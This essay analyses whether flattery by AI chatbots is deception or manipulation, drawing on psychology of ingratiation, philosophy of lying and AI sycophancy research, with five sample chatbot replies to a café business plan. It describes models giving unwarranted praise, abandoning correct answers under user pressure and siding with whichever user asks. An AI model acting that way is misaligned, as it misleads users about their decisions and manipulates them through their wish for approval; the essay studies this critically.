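# Flattery by AI as manipulation rather than deception

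## What flattery, ingratiation and sycophancy are

Flattery is praise given to win the favour of the person who receives it. In a well-known fable of Aesop's, a fox flatters a crow until she caws to show him that she has a voice, and drops the cheese from her beak. She loses the cheese because she wants the fox to think well of her, and she would have lost it even if her voice had been lovely.

Chatbots, which converse using language models trained on large amounts of text, now give praise of this sort too, often telling users that a question is brilliant or a poem moving. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that it described as "overly flattering or agreeable". AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers and companies describe it. Their complaint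 has usually been about honesty. OpenAI called the withdrawn model's replies disingenuous. The honesty section of its published rules for model behaviour forbids even white lies and refers to the rule against sycophancy. Shi and colleagues (2026) class sycophancy as a form of deception because agreeable answers may leave users with false beliefs.

On a rival account of what is wrong with flattery, it works on a person's wish for approval and can wrong them even when every sentence is true and they end up believing nothing false. That would make it manipulation, which means, very roughly, influence that bypasses a person's own assessment of reasons. Much depends on what the terms mean, and "flattery", "ingratiation" and "sycophancy" come from different literatures whose definitions never had to be consistent with each other.

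### Flattery

In everyday speech a flatterer is someone who says better things than he believes, which makes every flatterer insincere by definition. Psychologists use the word more widely. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, a set of experiments on how people judge leaders who reward their flatterers, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) define flattery as compliments and praise, "whether accurate or not", that aim to make the recipient like the speaker, for the speaker's own gain. They distinguish it from compliments given out of kindness. A colleague who says "Your talk was excellent" to help win a promotion is flattering you, even if the talk was excellent. A colleague who says it simply because they enjoyed the talk is giving you a compliment.

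On the psychologists' definition, whether praise is flattery depends on its purpose, not its truth. This is the more useful definition for deciding whether flattery is dishonesty or manipulation, because it doesn't assume an answer. Its drawback is that purposes are hard to see, and people usually have several at once. The colleague may admire the talk and also want the promotion. The definition doesn't specify how much of the motive has to be self-interested for a compliment to count as flattery.

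Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, also call the concept complex and elusive. They point out that a moral theory built on harms and rights treats flattery as wrong only when it harms somebody or violates a right, and so offers almost no account of flattery as such. They go back instead to the older ethics of virtue and vice and describe flattery as a "Platonic vice", one that brings out Plato's contrast between the real and the fake. This leaves room for argument about which part is fake. It could be the sentence, or it could be the appraisal that seems to lie behind it, in which case a true compliment might still be counterfeit.

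### Ingratiation

Flattery is one form of ingratiation, which the social psychologist Edward E. Jones named and first treated systematically in *Ingratiation* (1964). He defined ingratiation as a class of "strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" concerning how attractive one's own qualities are. When the fox praises the crow, for example, he is trying to influence her opinion of him.

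Jones described four main tactics.

- Praise, which he called other-enhancement. Typically the ingratiator exaggerates the other person's good qualities and leaves out the bad ones. Jones thought it worked because people find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and that it worked best on qualities the person secretly doubts.
- Agreement, from simple assent to the imitation of someone's whole manner. A change of mind is especially effective, since a person who comes round to your opinion seems to value it. Jones's advice to the would-be ingratiator was to disagree about trifles and agree where the other person needs the support.
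- Self-presentation: describing or displaying oneself in the way the other person is likely to admire. This can include admitting a weakness, which implies trust.
- Favours, which work because people tend to like those who do nice things for them.

Later psychologists added modesty, humour, name-dropping and a show of helplessness to the list. Jones also sorted ingratiation by its goal, which could be to get something, to avoid punishment, or only to win the other person's respect or approval. The last goal matters for the definition of flattery because it means that the "gain" need not be money or promotion, and can consist only of being liked.

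Jones's word "illicitly" needs explaining, since there is nothing shady about wanting people to like you. *Effects of the Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure Upon Attribution of Attractive Qualities* (Fisher, 1982) takes an explanation from a 1973 review by Jones and Wortman. It starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people in conversation keep an unspoken contract to help each other save face. The ingratiator exploits that contract for a benefit he hopes to collect later. He also depends on the other person for something and has less power than they do, and Jones and Wortman treated this dependency as a necessary condition for ingratiation. A chatbot fits the condition awkwardly, because a company depends on its users' custom, but it is much less obvious that the program depends on anybody.

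Because the ingratiator is after something, the effect of his praise depends heavily on why the recipient thinks he offered it. Fisher reports five explanations that Jones and Wortman thought a recipient might settle on. If she suspects manipulation, she thinks less of him. If she decides that he talks like this to everyone, she is likely to treat the praise as a verbal habit, and her opinion of him changes little. The same is true if she puts the praise down to the occasion, as with the nice things guests say about a dinner. If she thinks he was fibbing to spare her feelings, she may like him slightly more. If she thinks he is sincere, as he hopes, her liking for him increases.

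### Sycophancy in language models

Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who offers insincere praise to the powerful out of self-interest, so a sycophant is an ingratiator who targets the powerful. Some early writing on AI safety kept the motive and worried about models that would please people as a strategy, but most research since has dropped it. Ye and colleagues also treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, because in most experiments nobody can observe intent directly. In AI research, then, a model is sycophantic if it tends to agree with, praise or validate its users more than is warranted, whatever the reason. Unlike flattery, sycophancy in this sense includes agreement as well as praise and requires no purpose.

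Beyond that core, researchers have defined sycophancy in different ways. Perez and colleagues (2023) studied models that repeated a user's political or philosophical opinions back to them. Sharma and colleagues (2024) added models that change a correct answer when the user objects, and models that judge a poem or an argument more favorably when the user likes it. For questions with no agreed answer, Atwell and colleagues (2025) proposed counting a model as sycophantic when it moves further toward the user's position than an ideally rational reasoner would on the same evidence. Cheng and colleagues (2026) defined sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the image a person would like to have of themselves, which brought the AI literature back toward Goffman.

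Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 to see what the word covered. They sorted the behaviours by whether the output responds to the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (their abilities or feelings). They also separated explicit responses from implicit ones, which work through framing, omission or tone. The table gives the number of papers that dealt with each kind; one paper can count in several cells.

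| | Position: checkable claims | Position: opinions and values | Person: abilities and character | Person: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

The largest category, with 44 papers, covers models that give way over facts. In a typical experiment, researchers ask a factual question, reply "Are you sure?" when the model answers correctly, and count how often it changes its answer. Twelve papers cover explicit praise of the user, which is what most people would mean by flattery. Only one covers implied deference, where a model lowers its standards or adapts its feedback to suggest that the user is competent. That paper (Du and colleagues, 2025) is a conceptual typology with no benchmark.

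We may learn very little about models that flatter from findings about models that give in on facts. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that measures how readily a model yields when a user disputes a fact. It ranked as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in replies to people seeking advice. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) also found that agreement with a user's false claims and praise of the user correspond to separate directions in a model's internal activity, and that researchers can turn one up or down without the other.

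In one method for studying praise, researchers show a model the same piece of writing twice, once with a remark that the user likes it and once with a remark that the user doesn't, and measure how much warmer the feedback is in the first case. This detects feedback that follows the user's wishes, and nobody has to decide how good the writing is. Most other measures need a correct answer to compare against, so they find sycophancy only where there is also an error.

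### What the experts count

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 short descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less on what it is. Changing a correct answer to an incorrect one under pressure from the user scored highest, at 2.13, and unwarranted praise of the user scored 1.74. Leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored 0.39, and language that conveys deference scored 0.21, barely above neutral.

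The researchers concluded from the full set of ratings that explicitness matters only for sycophancy toward the user as a person. Experts rated this behaviour 1.15 on average when it was open and 0.14 when it was subtle. They rated behaviour toward the user's position about equally sycophantic whether it was open (1.13) or subtle (1.20).

I would be careful with that conclusion, for a reason that lies in the wording of the descriptions.

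The item on praise includes the word "unwarranted", and the item on validating feelings, which scored 1.40, specifies that the model does so whether or not it is appropriate. The item on deference has no such qualifier, and neither does "expresses excitement in engaging with the user", which is as explicit as anything on the list and scored −0.16. The experts may have been responding to excess, which happened to be mentioned in the descriptions of open behaviours such as praise and validation. The result is also somewhat fragile. When the researchers treated all negative ratings as zero, the pattern was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant (p = .108). The experts also disagreed widely. Ratings for deference had a standard deviation of 1.41 around a mean of 0.21, so a fair number of experts must have thought it plainly sycophantic.

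None of the 24 descriptions covers true praise that a model gives in order to please. The closest is agreement with a user's accurate belief, which the experts put on the non-sycophantic side of the scale, at about −0.6.

### Five replies about a café

A single example helps to distinguish the definitions. A user pastes a plan for a café into a chatbot and asks whether to put their savings into it. The plan is mediocre. The menu is well thought out, but the rent is high for the street and the budget leaves nothing for a slow first winter. Here are five replies the user might get.

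1. False praise: "This is an outstanding plan, and the numbers are solid." The numbers are not solid.
2. Chosen true praise. The reply sets out both faults, the rent and the missing reserve, in plain terms. It also praises the menu and the thought behind it. All of this is true, but the praise is there because it pleases the user.
3. Bare enthusiasm: "A café! Oh, wow. Okay, let's get into it!" A question about the lease follows. The tone is warm and excited, and the reply asserts nothing about the plan or the user.
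4. Announced flattery: "What a wonderful plan!" This comes from a system that has told the user at the outset that it praises everything.
5. Earned praise. The wording matches the chosen true praise exactly, faults included, but the praise is there because the menu merits it.

False praise is flattery by any definition, and it is the kind of praise the experts had in mind when they gave unwarranted praise 1.74. Earned praise is not flattery and serves as the control, but it is an awkward control because nobody could tell it from chosen true praise by comparing the two replies. The psychologists' definition separates them by purpose, which a taxonomy of outputs such as Ye and colleagues' cannot do. It is also fair to ask what the difference in purpose amounts to when a program writes both replies.

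True praise that has been selected still counts as flattery for Rogers and colleagues, for whom a compliment's accuracy doesn't matter. It fits Jones's account less well, because Jones's typical flatterer keeps quiet about bad qualities, while this reply spells them out. A strict reader could say the praise isn't sycophantic, since sycophancy is praise beyond what is warranted and this praise is fully warranted.

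Enthusiasm without praise isn't flattery, strictly speaking, but it could easily be ingratiation, which doesn't require a compliment. On average, the experts did not count it as sycophancy. Their average scores were just below zero for excitement at engaging with the user and −0.64 for a generally positive tone that isn't aimed at the user. Ordinary raters may see it differently. Rehani and colleagues (2026) built a scale for how sycophantic a chatbot seems and found that excitement was one of its three components, along with uncritical agreement and obsequiousness.

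Announced flattery is a test of how much the recipient's belief about the flatterer's motive matters. The user knows that the plan would have been praised whatever it was like, just as in Fisher's case of the person who flatters everyone. On Jones and Wortman's account, such praise should have little effect. Announced flattery is also hard to fit under Jones's definition, which requires the target to be a particular other person.

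If flattery is wrong because it is dishonest, false praise is clearly wrong, and announced flattery at least gives fair warning. The other two cases are harder. The user who gets true but selective praise knows about the rent and the missing reserve, and has heard nothing untrue about the menu. The user who gets only enthusiasm has heard no claim about the plan. If neither comes away with a mistaken belief, what, if anything, has gone wrong?

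## When flattery is a lie or a deception, and when it is neither

Philosophers have defined lying and deception precisely enough to test the definitions on the five café replies. But the definitions refer to what a speaker believes and intends, which makes them awkward to apply to a chatbot, so we first assume that a person wrote the replies. This person wrote the earned praise because they liked the menu, and the other four replies because they wanted the café's owner to like them.

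### Lying

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending them to believe it is true.

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and by bad luck the comrade is there. The prisoner lied, though his statement was true. A statement that the speaker believes is never a lie, however misleading it is. Philosophers call a misleading truth of this kind a palter. Suppose Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been ill for the past fortnight. He has, but she also had a date with him the night before.

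A lie is still a lie when nobody believes it, so a flatterer who says the numbers are solid without believing it has lied even if the owner knows better. Kind intentions don't change this either. A husband who thinks his wife's new dress is ugly and tells her it looks good has told a white lie, which is still a lie. The definition does exclude polite formulas that both sides understand. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" hasn't lied if the servant means only that this isn't a good time and expects the visitor to take it that way.

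Some praise may belong with the polite formulas. Wittig, in *Some Notes on Flattery*, suggests that someone who asks whether you liked the cake they baked will accept only one answer and has more or less consented to hearing it, so a kind untruth doesn't really deceive them. He still thinks untruthful flattery is lying, and notes that many people are reluctant to call it that. Such consent doesn't excuse false praise in the café case, because the owner was asking whether to risk their savings and presumably wanted to know the truth.

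Several philosophers think that a lie needs no intention to deceive. They point to cases such as a witness who is frightened of the defendant and gives false testimony on the record without wanting anyone to believe it. It seems natural to say the witness lied. The simplest definition of this type requires only that you state what you believe to be false, while stricter ones require that you also assert it in earnest or vouch for its truth.

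False praise is a lie on all of these definitions. They give different answers only for announced flattery. The speaker doesn't believe the compliment and, having warned the owner, doesn't intend them to believe it either, so it isn't a lie on the traditional definition. It is a lie on the simplest definition, which doesn't require that intention. It probably isn't one on the stricter definitions, since a speaker who has given that warning isn't vouching for any particular compliment. One could also object that "What a wonderful plan!" is an exclamation, not a statement, but it would be strange if a speaker could avoid lying by rearranging the sentence.

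An exclamation of bare enthusiasm, such as "A café! Oh, wow", can't be a lie because it contains no claim for the owner to believe or disbelieve. A fake smile can't be a lie for the same reason.

### Deception

A fake smile can deceive. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes an account on which deception covers true statements that mislead, actions that give a false impression, and deliberately withholding information when this leads someone to a false conclusion. On this account, deception can be inadvertent, but a deliberate deceiver must want someone to draw a false conclusion. Adding successful lies to this list gives the ordinary notion of deliberate deception, which is causing a false belief on purpose.

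If we consider only what the owner ends up believing about the café, the verdicts on the five replies are as follows.

| Reply | Lie, if lying requires an intention to deceive | Lie, if it doesn't | Deceives the owner about the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| False praise | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the owner believes it |
| Chosen true praise | No | No | No |
| Bare enthusiasm | No | No | Only if the owner hears a verdict in it |
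| Announced flattery | No | Depends on the definition | Not if the owner remembers the warning |
| Earned praise | No | No | No |

The entry for bare enthusiasm needs some defence. An owner who has asked about their savings and gets "Oh, wow" might well take it as a yes, in which case the reply has misled them much as a palter would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions an unsettled question about whether you can deceive people merely by keeping them from acquiring a true belief. If so, enthusiasm that steered the owner away from the budget would be deceptive even if they never took it for a verdict. But this reply goes straight on to ask about the lease, which will bring out the trouble with the rent. An owner who thinks "it sounds keen, now let's see what it says about my plan" has made no mistake about the café.

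True but selective praise is the more important of the cases that are neither a lie nor a deception. This reply mentions both faults. If it had praised the menu and left out the rent, it would have been a bad case of paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Many complaints about true but misleading flattery are about omissions of this kind.

### The argument that all flattery deceives

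Eylon and Heyd argue that even a flatterer who says only true things is a deceiver, because flattery misleads people about the compliment itself. Their argument in *Flattery* goes roughly like this:

1. A compliment is very like an assertion, and may be one. To tell the owner that the menu is well thought out is to say that it has a certain merit.
2. Assertion comes with a rule, which they take from the philosopher Timothy Williamson: assert something only if you know it. This is why we can learn things from what people tell us.
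3. A flatterer pays the compliment to win favour. He would have kept quiet if he had nothing to gain, and he might just as well have said something false if that had been more useful.
4. So his compliment does not pass on knowledge, even if it is true and he is a good judge with a reputation for reliability. That makes it worthless as a compliment.
5. Flattery succeeds only if the person flattered takes it for an honest compliment.
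6. So flattery succeeds only through a false belief, which the flatterer means the other person to have.

They add that the argument doesn't depend on Williamson's rule, because a weaker condition on assertion would be enough. If the rule does hold for compliments, they think it follows that having no ulterior motive is part of what complimenting is, as well as a moral principle. A false compliment without an ulterior motive might then be tact or politeness rather than flattery.

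Eylon and Heyd explain the conclusion by comparing flattery with bribery. Both are ways of winning someone over, flattery through vanity and bribery through material interest. If you bribe an official with a hundred gold coins, he knows what you are doing, and the coins have real value. The flattered official doesn't know what you are doing, and what you have given him is, in their word, counterfeit. A bribe usually has to be understood as a bribe to work, whereas flattery, on their account, has to go unrecognised.

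The comparison to forged money suits false praise. True praise from a flatterer seems to me more like a genuine coin from someone who would just as happily have paid with a forged one.

A flatterer's motive makes him unreliable if it means he might as easily have said something false. Wanting something isn't enough, because most people who say anything want something, including a friend who praises the menu to cheer the owner up. An unscrupulous flatterer would say something false as readily as something true. Another flatterer might go through the plan looking for something pleasant that is also true, and give no compliment if he can't find it. An owner who believes this second flatterer ends up right about the menu, and not by luck. Either flatterer could give praise that is true and chosen to please.

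One of Eylon and Heyd's own examples raises a further difficulty. They say that listing a woman's degrees and awards is appropriate when introducing her at a public lecture but is flattery when introducing her at a private dinner. Blank (2015), in *Mary Astell on Flattery and Self-Esteem*, takes this to be one of the two ways their flatterer can exploit the truth, the other being falsehood or exaggeration. But the guest of honour already knows what degrees she has. The introduction could not have taught her anything about them, however honest the host, so its failure to do so can't be what makes it flattery.

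Even an unscrupulous flatterer can fail to pass on knowledge without deceiving anyone. If he tells the owner that the menu is good, and it is, the owner has a true belief on poor grounds. To show that the owner has a false belief, we need the premise that the owner misread the flatterer's reason for saying it. The argument that the owner was deceived depends mostly on that premise, which has problems.

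Some flatterers don't intend to mislead anyone. Eylon and Heyd distinguish the manipulative flatterer (the "snake"), who coolly pursues a benefit, from the obsequious one (the "dog"), who craves attention and friendship from somebody of higher status. The dog is partly sincere and doesn't fully see his own motives. Eylon and Heyd concede that he isn't intentionally trying to deceive the person he praises, and they attribute his flattery to self-deception. So if deception means causing a false belief on purpose, the dog doesn't deceive anyone but himself.

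### Seeing through it

The second problem is that people can see through flattery and like it anyway. Eylon and Heyd treat this as a limiting case and quote George Bernard Shaw: "What really flatters a man is that you think him worth flattering." A boss might know that an employee is praising his golf swing to get a promotion, and still enjoy the praise because it shows that his favour is worth having.

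This is different from the flattery of Julius Caesar in Shakespeare's play, which they also discuss. One of the conspirators boasts that he can get Caesar to the Capitol by telling him that he hates flatterers, and that Caesar will cheerfully agree. Unlike Shaw's man, Caesar believes he is immune to flattery while it is working on him.

Eylon and Heyd reply that such cases are parasitic, since the satisfaction comes either from being the object of flattery or from some honest admiration that the person detects in it. They also note that the same person might react with anger or contempt. This seems right, but it concedes that flattery can work without deceiving. The boss correctly believes that the employee wants something from him and that this is a sign of his power. If anyone is mistaken, it is the employee, who thinks the compliment itself worked. If the boss then promotes the employee,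 the flattery will have achieved its purpose without giving the boss any false beliefs.

Flattery as a practice may depend on somebody being deceived, since nobody may enjoy being worth flattering if nobody ever takes a compliment at face value. But that would not be enough to defend the argument, because this particular boss could still see the matter exactly as it is.

Shaw's remark is less helpful for understanding announced flattery. A system that praises every plan hasn't singled the owner out as worth flattering, so if the praise pleases them, it must do so in some other way. Plutarch would probably not have worried about announced flattery. In *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, his essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, he wrote that the hidden kind is hard to deal with, unlike flattery that people openly avow or mean as a joke. Yet *Alignment Without Understanding*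 (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which praise from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer even though they recognised that it was insincere.

### When there may be no motive to misread

With a chatbot, it is harder even to say what the owner might be wrong about. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that language models have no interests, no concept of advantage and no social goals, so they resemble sycophants in what they produce but not in any intention behind it. Not everybody will agree, but if this is true, what might the owner falsely believe?

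Users might believe that the chatbot admires their menu. No doubt some do, and they are mistaken. But they would make the same mistake about earned praise, which has the same wording as true praise chosen to flatter and, on this view, no more of an admirer behind it. If the argument shows that earned praise is deceptive too, it is an argument about chatbots in general and shows nothing specific to flattery.

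Alternatively, the owner might believe that the praise depends on the quality of the menu, so that a dull menu would have got no compliment. This belief suits a machine better because it doesn't involve motives. Eylon and Heyd's argument leaves room for it, since they say in a footnote that a flatterer who is unaware of his own reasons is unreliable in much the same way as one who knows them. If a chatbot would have called any menu well thought out, an owner who relies on its opinion of menus has been misled about what that opinion is worth. I think this is the best version of the case that chatbot flattery deceives. It applies to a system that praises indiscriminately, even if it happens to be right about this menu. It doesn't apply to a system that picks out true things to say because users like hearing them, since that system would have had to find something else to praise if the menu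 had been dull.

Or the owner might have no belief about whether the compliment is honest. They read that the menu is well thought out, feel pleased, and move on to the part about the rent. If flattery succeeds only when the recipient believes the compliment is honest, then either this flattery has failed or the owner holds that belief without noticing. The second could be true, since we mostly take what people tell us at face value, and this might amount to a tacit belief in their sincerity. But enjoying praise may not require even that much. At one point Eylon and Heyd relax their own condition, allowing that flattery can also succeed if the recipient suppresses doubts about the flatterer's motives. Someone who has suppressed a doubt, or never had one, need not have acquired a false belief.

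It would help to know how many users are like this owner. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticized research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive it, even though the traditional idea of a sycophant assumes a human with motives. The scale by Rehani and colleagues is a start, but a user can find a chatbot obsequious without having an opinion about why it praised them.

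### Two ways of classifying flattery from AI

Researchers who classify the behaviour of AI systems need a definition of deception they can use before philosophers settle whether those systems have intentions. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one from earlier work by Park and colleagues, in which deception is the production of outputs that "systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients". Researchers can apply this definition without knowing anything about the system's inner life.

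Shi and colleagues then sort deceptive outputs by how goal-directed they are, what they misrepresent, and how they do it. A system might falsely tell a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it because the system lacks accurate information, because training rewarded agreement, or because the false belief serves an objective, such as keeping the user engaged. They call the first two cases behavioral deception and the third strategic deception, and they think most current sycophancy is behavioral. A system can deceive by fabricating information, omitting it, or engaging in "pragmatic distortion", which means saying something technically true that misleads by framing or emphasis.

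They put sycophancy under misreports of "belief and uncertainty", which means that a sycophantic system misrepresents its own assessment. This is closer to Eylon and Heyd than it looks, because both locate the deception in the appraisal. We can also sometimes check for this kind of misreport. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which separates agreement from praise, counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally. It has no such condition for praise, but a similar test would work for the café. We could show the model the same plan without any hint of whose it is and see whether it still calls the numbers solid. False praise would fail this test. Chosen true praise would pass, because the model would say the menu was good either way. The "No" in the table about the plan would also pass.

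That reply misreports neither the plan nor the model's own view of it.

The definition does catch some flattery that a fact-checker would miss. Shi and colleagues cite a finding from the research behind ELEPHANT, the benchmark for validation and indirectness, that models tend to take the user's side in a moral conflict whichever side the user is on. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, but together they are likely to leave one of the two parties with a mistaken idea of who was in the right. Few researchers measure this. Of the 50 benchmarks Shi and colleagues surveyed, all test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion, though none focuses on it.

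Their glossary, however, defines sycophancy as a tendency to produce outputs aligned with what the user seems to prefer, "even when false or suboptimal". The words "even when" imply that sycophantic outputs can also be true. True outputs that don't mislead in some other way fall outside the paper's definition of deception, so by its definitions some sycophancy isn't deceptive.

Du and colleagues instead describe flattery as "adjacent to but distinct from deception". They say deception centres on fabricating information or deliberately creating false beliefs, whereas a flatterer's statements may be accurate but biased in what they evaluate. But they also say flattery works by amplifying partial truths and playing down shortcomings. Shi and colleagues would call that pragmatic distortion and count it as deception, as would anyone who thinks that Mary deceived her boyfriend. On these cases,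 the two papers disagree about how broadly to define "deception" and hardly at all about flattery.

They differ substantively only over praise that doesn't downplay anything. Du and colleagues can still call it flattery, because they define AI sycophancy by its orientation toward pleasing the user, whether or not the content is accurate. But distinguishing such praise from deception doesn't establish what, if anything, is wrong with it.

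*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more broadly, but its definition also excludes chosen true praise and bare enthusiasm. It doesn't require factual error. It requires a cue from the user that invites alignment, a response that moves toward it, and a resulting loss of epistemic integrity, such as a failure to correct the user when correction is due. Chosen true praise is excluded because it still corrects the owner on both points that need it, and bare enthusiasm because warmth and support are not enough on their own.

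Neither lying nor deception explains the remaining replies, chosen true praise and bare enthusiasm. Eylon and Heyd's argument applies to chosen true praise only if the owner has a false belief about why the praise was given or what it is worth. It doesn't apply to bare enthusiasm, because they hold that flattery contains an explicit assertion of merit, and "Oh, wow" asserts nothing. Lying and deception also fail to explain announced flattery if the owner remembers the warning and the praise still has some influence on them. Anyone who thinks flattery is wrong only when it is dishonest should have no objection to these replies, even if a company chose them because they keep the owner coming back.

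## Why people respond to flattery, including flattery they see through

Selective but true praise and bare enthusiasm would hardly be worth arguing about if they had no effect on the café's owner. Psychologists have studied ingratiation since the 1960s and have good evidence that it works, but weaker evidence about what people believe while it is working on them. An experiment can show that praise changed somebody's behaviour without showing whether a false belief caused the change.

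### How praise works on people

Most people think well of themselves and want to keep doing so, a wish psychologists call the self-enhancement motive. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, a study of how simulated onlookers affect language students, presents this motive as a crucial reason people come to like those who flatter them.

The wish makes praise pleasant, and people come to like whoever gives it a little more. The wish also makes praise easy to believe. Rogers and colleagues point out that compliments tend to agree with what people already think of themselves, so people often don't examine the motives behind them. If the café's owner has always thought they were good at putting menus together, someone who tells them so just seems observant.

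How much a compliment pleases people doesn't depend only on whether they believe it. A restaurant owner who is confident about the menu should easily believe praise for it but may not get much out of it, while an owner with doubts should find the praise harder to believe and want it more. Jones's view that flattery works best on qualities people secretly doubt suggests that wanting the compliment matters more than believing it.

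Praise also works through reciprocity, the tendency to like people who like us. This does depend on a belief, since the owner has to think the speaker thinks highly of them. If the speaker doesn't, the owner's liking rests on a mistake. If the speaker really admires the menu but mentions it in order to be liked, the owner is still right about the admiration.

Some reciprocity depends less on believing the compliment. Research cited by Rogers and colleagues suggests that compliments make people feel indebted, and that they respond with favourable treatment. Most people who accept a free piece of cheese at a market stall know why the stallholder is offering it, and some still feel awkward about leaving without buying any. A compliment could likewise create a sense of obligation in someone who sees the motive behind it.

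A request often follows the compliment, and Rogers and colleagues give several reasons why a leader might grant it. Refusing people is uncomfortable, and leaders may worry about seeming cold. The flatterer's goodwill is immediate, while criticism from everybody else is uncertain. A leader could act on all of these reasons without being wrong about the flatterer.

### How large the effect is

Gordon (1996) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*. He found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people evaluated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked him. The size of the effects depended on the tactic, how transparent it seemed, whether the ingratiator aimed it at a superior, a subordinate or an equal, and whether the person judging him was the target or an onlooker.

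Later meta-analyses measured similar effects, though mostly for impression management, a broader category that covers any attempt to control the impression one makes on others, including self-promotion as well as ingratiation. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) compares three of these meta-analyses, by Higgins and colleagues (2003), Barrick and colleagues (2009) and Levashina and colleagues (2014). The table gives the correlations, where 0 means the tactic and the outcome are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly.

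| Meta-analysis | Behaviour | Outcome or setting | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | Ingratiation | Laboratory studies | 0.33 |
| Higgins and colleagues | Ingratiation | Field studies | 0.21 |
| Barrick and colleagues | Impression management | Laboratory studies | 0.30 |
| Barrick and colleagues | Impression management | Field studies | 0.36 |
| Barrick and colleagues | Impression management | Interview ratings | 0.47 |
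| Barrick and colleagues | Impression management | Job performance ratings | 0.15 |
| Levashina and colleagues | Tactics focused on the interviewer | Structured interviews | 0.13 |
| Levashina and colleagues | Self-promotion | Structured interviews | 0.26 |

Squaring the correlations from Higgins and colleagues shows that, in the laboratory, about 11% of the variation in outcomes goes along with variation in ingratiation. In the field, the share is about 4%. Many of their studies combined interview ratings, performance ratings and measures of career success into one outcome, so the figures don't show exactly which of these ingratiation helped with.

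The evidence for a difference between laboratory and field results is weaker than it looks. Barrick and colleagues found a slightly larger effect in the field, though they considered the difference insignificant. Peck and Levashina found a somewhat stronger effect on interview ratings in the laboratory. They had predicted this because real interviewers have to answer for their hiring choices, while participants in an experiment don't. Participants may also assume that whatever the experimenter shows them is relevant to the rating.

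This is relevant to the café, though it doesn't settle much. Like an employer, the owner has a lot at stake in the plan, which should make them careful about it, but they have much less at stake in deciding whether they like the chatbot.

Peck and Levashina also found that people already in the labour market used impression management more effectively in interviews than students did. Tactics focused on the other person, such as flattery, worked better on performance ratings than in interviews. This is a little surprising, since a supervisor has months of evidence about an employee. Their explanation is that self-promotion becomes less believable as people get to know each other, while ingratiation still makes a manager like a subordinate and see the two of them as similar.

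These averages can't show whether flattery works without a false belief, because they don't separate honest praise from dishonest praise. Peck and Levashina's definition of impression management includes both authentic and deceptive behaviour, and *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior* (2026) points out that ingratiation can be sincere. Some of the correlation in the field studies may come from employees who like their bosses, tell them so, and get on well with them.

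Gordon's contrast between liking and evaluation is more informative. A performance rating expresses a belief about somebody's work. If compliments raise the rating and the work is no better, the rater probably has a false belief, though it is about the work rather than the compliment. Liking someone isn't a belief. Gordon found a stronger effect on liking, which we would expect if flattery acted mainly on feelings. But ratings might just be harder to shift, because a supervisor can check a rating against the work and has nothing similar to check liking against.

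Wayne and Liden (1995), in *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, studied how impression management affects performance ratings among real supervisors and subordinates. They measured the subordinate's impression management, how much the supervisor liked the subordinate, and how similar the supervisor thought the two of them were six weeks after each pair began working together. They collected performance ratings after six months. Impression management had a significant indirect effect on the ratings, and the results overall supported their model, in which impression management affects ratings through liking and perceived similarity.

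Perceived similarity is a belief, and it is false if the subordinate has been faking agreement, but liking may not require a false belief. Their results are therefore consistent with both flattery that misleads and flattery that doesn't. They measured liking at the same time as impression management, so some subordinates may have been nicer to supervisors who already liked them.

### The person praised and the people watching

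People are less suspicious of praise when they receive it than when they watch somebody else receive it, which seems to favour the view that flattery depends on a mistake. Rogers and colleagues trace this finding to work by the psychologist Roos Vonk (2002), who argued that recipients want to believe the good things they hear about themselves. Onlookers gain nothing from the compliment, so they are more likely to think the person giving it has a cynical motive.

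Even if both groups heard the same words from the same person and only the flattered group believed them, vanity didn't necessarily mislead that group. The difference shows only that the groups can't both be right. The onlookers may be too cynical, and recipients sometimes know things that onlookers don't, such as whether they deserved the compliment. If vanity did mislead the recipients, Vonk's finding would be a case of influence through a false belief, which people acquire because they want approval.

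Gordon's meta-analysis also found a similar difference between targets and onlookers, and Peck and Levashina found that impression management affected interview ratings more when its target did the rating than when an observer did. These results support Vonk's contrast, but they concern ratings, so they don't show that different beliefs about motive produce it. Peck and Levashina considered a more mundane explanation, that interviewers have to ask questions, listen and judge all at once, which makes it harder to separate charm from competence.

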